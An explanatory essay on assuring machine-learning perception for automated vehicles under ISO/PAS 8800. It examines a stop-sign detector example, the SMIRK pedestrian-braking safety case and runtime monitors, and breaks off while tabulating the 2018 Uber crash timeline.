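ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a way to argue that a perception model's misses are rare enough, although it sets no limit on them. In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example of the method, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). Richard Hawkins of the University of York, who wrote it, sits on the British counterpart of the ISO committee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. He works through the case of a camera-based road-sign detector, from a vehicle-level hazard to a test result, mostly using stop signs. The car is hypothetical, and Hawkins assumes that other work deals with hardware faults. He goes through the process once, though a real project would repeat it many times.

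### The lifecycle and the AMLAS method

In each phase of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, developers have to produce "work products", which are documents, datasets or software that an assessor can inspect.

| Phase | What developers produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the inputs the system must handle, safety requirements, list of known weaknesses | Three requirements, SR1 to SR3 |
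| Design | Architecture, development process, the trained component | Two measurable requirements, MLR1 and MLR2, and a detector |
| Data | Dataset lifecycle, dataset requirements, safety analysis of the data | Five requirements, DR1 to DR5, and three datasets |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated system, validation report | Tests of the detector alone |
| Operation | Field data, repeated review of the safety argument, new approval after retraining | Not covered |

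Hawkins's safety argument follows AMLAS, a method he and his York colleagues published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template of claims, which developers fill in with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence in a full application.

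The top claim is that, in its defined environment, the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. The claims below it are that engineers translated those requirements correctly into measurable ones, that the data and training were adequate, and that independent tests confirm the result. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the vehicle-level analysis chose the right requirements. Evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole car. If the requirements are too weak, the car can be dangerous even when every claim about the component is true.

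### From missed signs to missed frames

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. In Hawkins's example, a vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, though he does not give the number. He attributes this analysis to ISO 26262, but a miss that occurs without any fault in the system falls under ISO 21448.

The detector processes single video frames, so the limit on missed signs has to become a limit on frames. Hawkins lists what the conversion depends on, including the frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs before it acts, and the braking distance. He then states three requirements:

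- SR1: the detector must find a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. A sign that applies only to an exit lane could otherwise make the car brake on the motorway.

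The 80 metres are plausible. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, can stop within that distance from 64 km/h, ignoring reaction time. The 95% is harder to defend. At a steady 50 km/h, the car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or 173 frames at 30 frames a second. If the detector misses 5% of frames at random, it misses each sign in about nine frames, and tracking easily fills the gaps. But a detector also scores 95% if it detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the other one, perhaps because that sign is faded. If the car passes 1,000 stop signs in 1,000 miles (an invented figure), the first detector misses practically none of them and the second misses 50. Both detectors meet SR1, so SR1 does not enforce the limit on missed signs from which Hawkins derived it. A requirement on the probability of missing a whole sign would enforce that limit.

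SR2 is ambiguous, but it probably means that the detector may report a non-existent sign in at most 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that allows a false detection about every three seconds. If the car reacts only to three detections in a row and the errors are independent, three false detections in a row occur about once in a million frames, or once in nine hours of driving. But if the cause is an advertising board that looks like a stop sign, the error repeats in frame after frame and the car brakes. SR1 and SR2 are both adequate only if errors in neighbouring frames are independent, which is unlikely because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture.

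### One score for three requirements

To make the requirements measurable, Hawkins replaces all three with one metric. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and MLR2 requires the same minimum across a list of weather, lighting and sign conditions.

Mean average precision is based on how much the detected box overlaps the true one. This overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, but Hawkins does not state the threshold he used.

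Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve, and a perfect score is 1. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all classes, so it equals average precision when the stop sign is the only class.

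An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets any of the three safety requirements. A detector that never raises a false alarm, finds 90% of the signs in the test images and cannot find the other 10% at any threshold would have an average precision of exactly 0.90. It would pass MLR1 but fail the 95% requirement in SR1.

Precision, the share of reported stop signs that are real, depends on how many of the test images contain one. Consider a detector that finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of the images without a sign. Its precision is 99% if half of the test images contain a stop sign, but 49% on a road where one frame in a hundred does.

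Position is the weakest part of the example, because intersection over union (IoU) barely changes when the detector gets the distance wrong. Assume a sign 75 centimetres wide and a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. At 80 metres the sign is about 19 pixels wide. An error of 1.2 metres sideways shifts the box by 30 pixels, so it no longer overlaps the true box and the IoU falls to zero. If the detector instead puts the sign 1.2 metres too far away, the box shrinks by only about 0.3 pixels and the IoU is still 0.97. Hawkins does call for a check that links overlap to distance, but it runs in the wrong direction. It would show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, whereas safety depends on showing that every box that breaks the limit has too little overlap.

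The AMLAS guidance (Hawkins et al., 2021) warns that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. It lists simulating a system that obeys the requirements, and observing what happens, as a common way to check them. A detector that is blind to one sign in twenty can satisfy both SR1 and MLR1, so simulating one could have exposed the problem before anyone trained a model.

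### Five requirements for the data

MLR2 applies to six features of the surroundings: rain, fog and glare (four settings each), and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign (three settings each). The data requirements must ensure that the training and test images reflect these features, using the four AMLAS criteria of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

| Requirement | Criterion | How Hawkins checks it |
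|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | Relevance | The camera was a different one, with comparable characteristics and the same resolution |
| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so the team removed signs that the UK does not use |
| DR3: every labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Accuracy | Trained labellers, with random checks of their work |
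| DR4: equal numbers of each sign in the UK's 2016 regulations | Balance | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: images of every viable combination of conditions | Completeness | There was too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images |

The safety argument uses this table to claim that the data were good enough to teach and test what MLR1 and MLR2 require. Some of the checks do not fully cover the requirements. The full dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, but the UK regulations prescribe far more than 43 signs, so DR4 cannot hold as written. Removing German signs that have no British counterpart also does not make the remaining signs look like their British counterparts.

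*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a small network trained on German signs that classified 96.5% of German test images correctly. Its accuracy was only 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese signs, even though the testers had removed every sign class that Germany does not share.

DR5 is hard to meet with real images alone. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, while 52,000 images in 43 classes make about 1,200 per class. Hawkins sets a fifth of them aside for internal testing, which leaves roughly 970 for training. Even with only one image per combination, a class would run out of images long before covering them all. Some combinations are not viable, such as dense fog with strong glare, but many of the viable ones will still have no real image. If the images come from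 video, with 30 frames per sign, the 1,200 images in a class would show only 40 different signs.

Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Any two conditions here have at most 16 combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen images per class could cover all pairs. This approach would miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as a damaged sign in rain at night.

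In the example, the team fills the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. People check random samples. Those checks can show that the images look right to a person, but only tests with real images of rain can show whether the detector responds to artificial rain as it does to real rain.

### Training, independent testing and the haze result

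Hawkins uses YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of detectors that find and classify all objects in one pass through the network. Training starts from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, which saves time because the scenes are similar. The team trains many candidates, keeps those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test images, and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. The team records the reasons for each choice in a development log, which is the evidence for the claim that the training process was appropriate.

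Choosing the best of many candidate models on the same test images favours models that were partly lucky on those images. This is one reason for using separate verification data. People outside the development team assemble this data, adding images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that experts consider hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The developers do not see these images, so they cannot tune the model to them.

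The team expects fog to be the hardest condition for this camera, so Hawkins sets a further target of spotting stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team uses DeepCert to find the point at which the model fails. This method gradually increases a disturbance such as haze and combines tests with formal proofs. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

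This is the only measured result in the example, and it is unclear what it implies about performance on the road. DeepCert's developers designed it for image classifiers, which label a whole picture, and Hawkins does not explain how he adapted it to a detector that also has to find the sign. He gives no figure for human drivers. MLR2 lists fog as "low", "med" or "high" but does not define where 0.5 falls.

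A rough conversion is possible. Simulated haze commonly blends every pixel with a uniform fog colour, so suppose that 0.5 means an equal mix. In real fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls with distance:

t = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%. For a sign 80 metres away, an equal mix corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, or thin fog. If visibility were 100 metres, the sign's haze level would be 0.91, far beyond the tested limit. The level would fall to 0.5 only when the car was 23 metres from the sign. A car braking gently can stop in that distance from about 35 km/h.

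When a component meets its requirements for only some of its inputs, as here, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can restrict the ODD, for example by setting a limit on fog, as Hawkins mentions. The car then needs a way to measure fog while driving. The vehicle team can use the haze curve to decide where to set the limit, provided that somebody first converts the haze value of 0.5 into metres of visibility.

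### Average accuracy and collisions

Many researchers doubt that an average such as mean average precision can measure safety, because it counts every error equally. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign. Misreading it as 30 mph makes the car drive too slowly, while misreading it as 70 mph could kill someone.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about vehicles in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. A car brakes slightly early if its detector places a lorry a metre too close, but it may hit the lorry if the detector places it a metre too far away. The ordinary overlap metric scores both errors the same. Their alternative gives full marks to a box that covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the real object. They average this score with the detection score of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset.

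In an earlier study, members of the group compared detectors in a driving simulator. Ignoring the sign, the correlation between a detector's score and its collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for the combined safety metric. Squaring these figures shows that the two scores account for 49% and 86% of the variation in collision rate, respectively. The researchers designed the combined metric themselves, so a test by an independent group would carry more weight.

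The choice of metric can also reverse an engineering decision. Liao and colleagues evaluated a lidar detector that receives extra data from roadside sensors. The roadside data raised the detector's score from 57.0 to 67.5 on the usual metric. When they gave more weight to the side of each object that faces the car, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The roadside data helped the detector find objects but also shifted some bounding boxes away from the car.

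They then used this weighting to train SparseDrive, a model that both perceives and plans. Averaged over ten training runs, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its standard detection score slipped from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who selected models by the standard score would have rejected the safer one. The collision rate comes from checking planned paths against recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car, so the size of the improvement on a real road is uncertain. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the same kind of training improved both scores in two camera-only detectors.

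Other groups weight errors by the danger of a collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses safe-distance rules to define zones around the car and penalises missed objects inside them. *EPSM* (2025) rates each object by how critical it is and combines the result with a lane-detection score, giving more weight to the worse of the two. According to both papers, a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

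For the stop-sign detector, these metrics could be misleading. The car is unlikely to hit a roadside sign, so a metric based on collisions with detected objects may give the sign little or no weight, even though missing it puts the car in danger from traffic on the crossing road. Weighted metrics are clearly better than a plain average for choosing between detectors of vehicles and pedestrians, but developers still have to derive the weights from the hazard.

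### What a robustness proof covers

Unlike a test, which checks individual images, a formal proof can cover infinitely many. It usually shows that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a given image changes by more than a small amount ε. Verification tools prove this by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can take. For example, if an output is 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is positive for every allowed input. Over many layers, the calculated ranges become too wide to settle the question, so the tools split the problem into smaller cases, which can take hours or days.

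Verification tools can still attempt only problems much smaller than those a car's cameras would pose. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report included a traffic-sign benchmark with 45 problems, based on three images for each of three small networks. The largest images were 64 × 64 pixels. Another benchmark used a YOLO detector, but its designers had replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 × 52 pixels. A high-definition camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. The tools had to prove only that at least one box would keep reporting the right object, so extra boxes around objects that do not exist would not have violated the property.

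*LipSSD* (2026) also concludes that formal verification does not yet work for large detection models and datasets. A related technique, median smoothing, runs a detector on many noisy copies of an image to derive guarantees for both the boxes and the classes. Its guarantees also cover only small changes to the pixels.

The tools can be wrong. On the competition's main benchmarks, the winning tool settled 2,575 problems without a known error, but three of the other six gave 62 answers between them that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool that relies on sampling and offers no strict proof. The organisers also found inputs that violated a network's stated property on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. A proof about a network on a workstation therefore may not hold for the compiled version in the car.

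Even a correct proof may not cover the conditions a car meets on the road. Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 is little help in predicting how it copes with rain. Rain changes many pixels by large amounts and in patterns. DeepCert partly addresses this by modelling disturbances such as haze and blur, but its guarantees about haze hold only for the mathematical model of it.

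Proofs work best when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Tools can check its advice over whole ranges of those inputs. Camera images can't be described in a comparable way, because nobody can write down which sets of pixels are stop signs.

### What to show, and how to show it

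Engineers who have to apply the standards complain that they specify what to demonstrate but not how. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which has regulatory approval and drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper objects that ISO 21448 requires developers to break down a risk limit for the vehicle into requirements for its components but is vague about the method, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. The stop-sign example has the same gap, since Hawkins names the factors that lead from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames but shows no calculation.

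In BMW's approach, engineers estimate each component's failure rate from data and work out the vehicle's risk from the design. In an example with invented numbers, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, the engineers add one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the whole car would take around 100,000 encounters without a miss, a hundred times as many.

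The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If a shared cause blinds two sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal it. Even so, the calculation makes the assumption explicit, so a critic can challenge it, which a figure of 95% alone would not allow.

ISO's defence is that AI has too many uses in vehicles for one set of detailed requirements, and it is a strong one. Suppose one car has a map that shows 99% of stop signs, and another has no map. If map errors and camera errors are independent, a camera that misses one sign in 100 gives the first car a combined miss rate of one in 10,000. To match that, the second car needs a camera that misses only one sign in 10,000. A universal threshold for cameras would be too strict for the first car or too lax for the second. ISO/PAS 8800 does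 include a section on designing metrics and thresholds, and an annex of typical metrics.

This defence addresses the demand for a universal number, but not BMW's complaint that there is no method for deriving one. A standard could require every developer to show how it calculated the detector's threshold from the vehicle's risk limit, without prescribing what the threshold should be.

AMLAS also has practical limits. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, reports that AMLAS evidence is laborious to produce and that few tools automate the work. AMLAS also concentrates on development and offers less for models that keep learning or adapting on the road.

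Another application of ISO/PAS 8800 shows why the numbers in safety requirements need checking. Abbaspour and colleagues derived nine requirements for the perception module that decides whether a car is on a suitable road, including limits on sensor drift and response times. One requirement demands at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The module produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, which is 1,800 times the limit set in the same requirement.

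Abbaspour and colleagues also propose comparing measured risk with a target for the whole system, for example one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The system then meets the target only if at most one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event, and that ratio would need its own evidence. They present their requirements as a proof of concept and report no tests against them.

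Skoglund and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had already trained to estimate a battery's charge. They fixed single bits in its voltage, current and temperature inputs at 0 or 1 and compared the estimates with the original ones. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors in the estimates. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature readings more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the estimates the least. The size of an input error was a poor guide to its effect, so the researchers could only find out which inputs mattered by running the network. They propose a simple monitor without AI to block dangerous estimates, but have not yet tested how well it works.

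## SMIRK: a pedestrian-braking system with a published safety case

SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians, comes with public code, 185 gigabytes of public data and a full safety case for its learned component, whereas the stop-sign example contains only one measured result. Markus Borg and colleagues, from the research institute RISE and several Swedish companies, published the safety case in 2022 in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it was the first complete and transparent safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson offer the system to other researchers as a test bed.

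SMIRK is a Level 1 system that brakes and leaves everything else to the driver. It runs in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. They kept the ODD as small as they could: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### From radar echo to brake

1. A radar tracks an object ahead, and the software divides its distance by its closing speed. If the result is below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector. At 70 km/h, this happens about 78 metres before a stationary pedestrian.
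2. The detector, a small version of YOLO, searches the image for a pedestrian.
3. If it reports one, a second network, called an autoencoder, checks whether the figure resembles the training images.
4. A set of rules checks that the detection is plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

The autoencoder is a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the car is driving and flags those the car should not rely on. It receives an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel a detection but cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed.

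This order reflects the team's hazard analysis. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract hard braking that happens for no reason, so the team used the monitor to guard against needless braking. The same choice would be much harder to defend in a Level 4 car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

### Requirements and simulated tests

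The simulator offers eight human figures. The team ran 616 scenarios with each, varying walking speed, direction and distance, and another 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to represent non-pedestrian objects on the road. They trained the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, plus the cylinder. They reserved a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final verification. Engineers who had not worked on the model led these tests, which covered 208,884 images.

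| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it classified pyramids as pedestrians. The autoencoder rejected all the simple shapes, including the pyramids, and the team concluded that the combined system met every requirement.

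That conclusion is doubtful for the last row. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences pass, which allows 1% to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. The 93% in the first row also has a weak basis, because the team took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than deriving it from the risk on country roads.

The autoencoder removed 307 false detections within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses, nine for each false detection. The ratio depends on the test set, in which 97% of images show a pedestrian, and would look better on a road where most radar echoes come from other things. But every added miss occurred within 50 metres, where the car has least time to brake, and most of them involved one person:

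| Figure | Images with a miss, detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Each figure appears in about 69,000 images. Most misses of the child occur beyond 80 metres, outside the ODD. The detector had found the road worker in 99.9% of images, but he accounts for 92% of the added misses, probably because his work clothes look unlike anything in the training data. SMIRK treats a rejection as permanent, so one rejected image can cancel emergency braking for him altogether. Road workers are also among the people more likely to be standing on a country road.

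The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

The developers are frank about the limits. Hardly anything in their simulated scenes varies except the clouds, so the detector has met very few things that are not pedestrians. Every human figure has the same radar signature, and the system has never had to share a car with other assistance functions. Their industrial partners worried about liability, so the paper leaves out most details of which company did what. (Regulators have since written rules on when simulation counts as evidence.)

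### Four ways to raise an alarm

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training set, so a large reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the copy, suggests something unfamiliar. SMIRK's autoencoder discards 97% of the data and raises an alarm if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is a typical error of about 6% of the full range per pixel.

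The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which let it detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone. A cone that covers 1,000 of the image's 361,000 pixels, with a squared error of 0.1 in each, raises the average error by only 0.0003. The team therefore cropped the image to the detected object. The method was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres.

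The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the detector's own confidence score is low. This takes almost no extra computation, but networks often assign high scores to wrong answers, and a pedestrian the detector misses may have no score at all.

Each layer of a neural network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. A feature-distance monitor stores typical values from the training data and measures how far a new image's features are from them. If a feature averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 17 is 3.5 standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features and allows for correlations between them. Another version measures the distance to the most similar training images. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues found no agreement on which layer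 or distance works best.

In an ensemble, several separately trained networks process the same image, and the monitor raises an alarm if their outputs disagree. If five networks score a figure at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.31. Five scores of 0.62 would have the same average but a standard deviation of zero. Five networks need five times the computing power of one. Monte Carlo dropout, a less demanding variant, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, but it still needs several runs per image.

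### Why most alarms are false

All four methods produce a number, and engineers must choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts normal driving more often.

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones, and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million scenes, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar ones. About 99% of its alarms are therefore false, even though it classifies 99% of all scenes correctly. If it processes one scene a second, it raises about 36 false alarms an hour. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one familiar scene in 10,500.

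Real monitors are much weaker than this invented one. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar detector on the nuScenes driving data. Their monitor had to flag every frame in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Such misses occurred in 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15%).

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags |
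|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

By these figures, the monitor raises about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones at the 95% setting. The probability of a miss is 18% when there is an alarm, only slightly higher than the overall 15%. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not a safety mechanism on its own. They tested one detector on one dataset and counted a box more than three metres out of place as a miss.

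A common summary of such a trade-off is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. The best version of TRIM scored 0.704. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that are easy to detect, so the highest confidence score rises as a miss becomes more likely.

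### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

SMIRK's autoencoder performs out-of-distribution detection, which means looking for inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong target and that researchers should judge monitors by how many of a network's errors they catch. In one example, they brightened small photographs until a network's accuracy fell to 80%. A monitor that rejected all these pictures as unfamiliar would throw away four correct answers for each wrong one. It would also accept every mistake the network made on ordinary pictures.

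Recent evidence supports them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether monitors could flag cases where a YOLO detector had missed a person in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Three standard out-of-distribution methods had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and had an AUROC of 0.929.

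The detector found 64.3% of all people in the test images. Among the images that the new monitor accepted, at a threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5%. The improvement comes from setting difficult images aside, and the people in them remain undetected. In rain, snow or fog, which the monitor had not trained on, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% on unfamiliar kinds of image as well, but their results average 34.2% across six kinds, including cartoons and tattoos. Running DINO beside the detector also takes considerable computing time, which they have not yet measured.

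Out-of-distribution detection may be more useful for monitoring a fleet than for judging a single image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that monitors should also detect gradual shifts in the data as a whole. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 alarms in 10,000 unrelated images, give or take 10. If the number rises to 200 after a new kind of scooter goes on sale, the data has changed, even though most of the individual alarms still mean nothing.

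### Can the car trust a score of 0.8?

A well-calibrated detector is one whose scores match reality, so that 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are real objects. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measure calibration for 3D detectors on nuScenes by sorting detections into bins by score:

calibration error = Σ (share of detections in bin) × |average score − share that are real|

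If 80 of 100 detections with an average score of 0.9 are real, and 45 of another 100 with an average score of 0.5 are real, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a score. Dividing by 2, for example, reduces a raw output of 2.2 to 1.1, which lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75. Engineers choose the constant using a set of test images, and the method works as long as the road looks like those images. It can fail in heavy rain or snow because it uses the same constant for every detection.

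Beemelmanns and colleagues instead vary the correction for each detection, depending on how closely its features resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data. They report better calibration than the standard methods for both a camera and a lidar detector, in normal and altered conditions. Their method also corrects the detector's uncertainty estimate for an object's position, which matters for sensor fusion. In the earlier fusion example, the combined distance of 39.3 metres was close to the radar's estimate because the camera's uncertainty estimate was larger. If the camera's uncertainty had been wrongly estimated as equal to the radar's, the result would have been 40.5 metres.

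Calibration error does not measure how many objects the detector misses, because the formula includes only detections. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians can have a calibration error of zero.

### When the monitor is a neural network too

The most serious objection to learned monitors is that they have the same kind of weakness as the models they check. If the detector misses people with umbrellas because its training data contained few, a monitor trained on the same data may not flag the error. Using a different network for the monitor does not remove this problem and can add new errors, as SMIRK's road worker example shows.

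Such a monitor's performance is also hard to quantify in a safety case. Engineers can measure its false alarms on ordinary driving data, but nobody has a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs it should detect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that a learned monitor's detection rate therefore cannot be justified as an absolute number.

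The same paper recommends simpler checks whose effect engineers can estimate. Suppose a detector is meant only for Germany, half of all uses outside its intended scope happen abroad, and satellite positioning identifies 99% of those. This check would then catch 49.5% of out-of-scope uses. It doesn't help with umbrellas, but its failures are mostly unrelated to the detector's. Rain sensors and limits on speed could help in a similar way.

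Checking detections over time is another partial solution. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm if an object flickers in and out of successive images, which real objects do not do. The rule needs no training, but it cannot help with a pedestrian whom the detector never reports. TRIM learns from four frames covering 1.5 seconds. It reduced false alarms at the 95% setting from 82% with a single-frame version to 76%, a small but real gain. Comparing detections with data from other sensors can reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every image, provided that the other sensors do not fail for the same reason.

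Even after a correct alarm, the system still needs a safe way to respond. It can't simply return no answer, as a photo-sorting program can, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design in which SMIRK prompted the driver to take over when it rejected an image. With a collision less than four seconds away, the driver would have very little time to react. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

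Degraded driving modes are the most convincing reply, because they make a false alarm less disruptive. The car in the first example had 1.9 seconds to detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h it would need only 5 metres to stop, which leaves 4.2 seconds for detection. If the invented monitor with 36 false alarms an hour slowed the car for ten seconds each time, the car would drive slowly for 10% of the time, which is annoying but much safer than 36 emergency stops. The perception software can also give a less specific answer. If it cannot distinguish a car from a lorry, it can report "vehicle", which is often enough to keep a safe distance.

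Whether such a mode makes driving safer depends on both the monitor and the response. Researchers can test this by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor and counting the collisions it prevents and the delays it causes. They would need far more scenarios than SMIRK's 25 pedestrian ones, only four of which involved the road worker. The car braked correctly in all four.

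## Two crashes without a hardware fault: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In two crashes on American roads, a self-driving car detected a pedestrian several seconds before hitting her, and investigators found no hardware failure in either car. Most of the errors were in how the software used its detections and in how the companies tested and operated the cars.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street-lit road away from any crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and an operator in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

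| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
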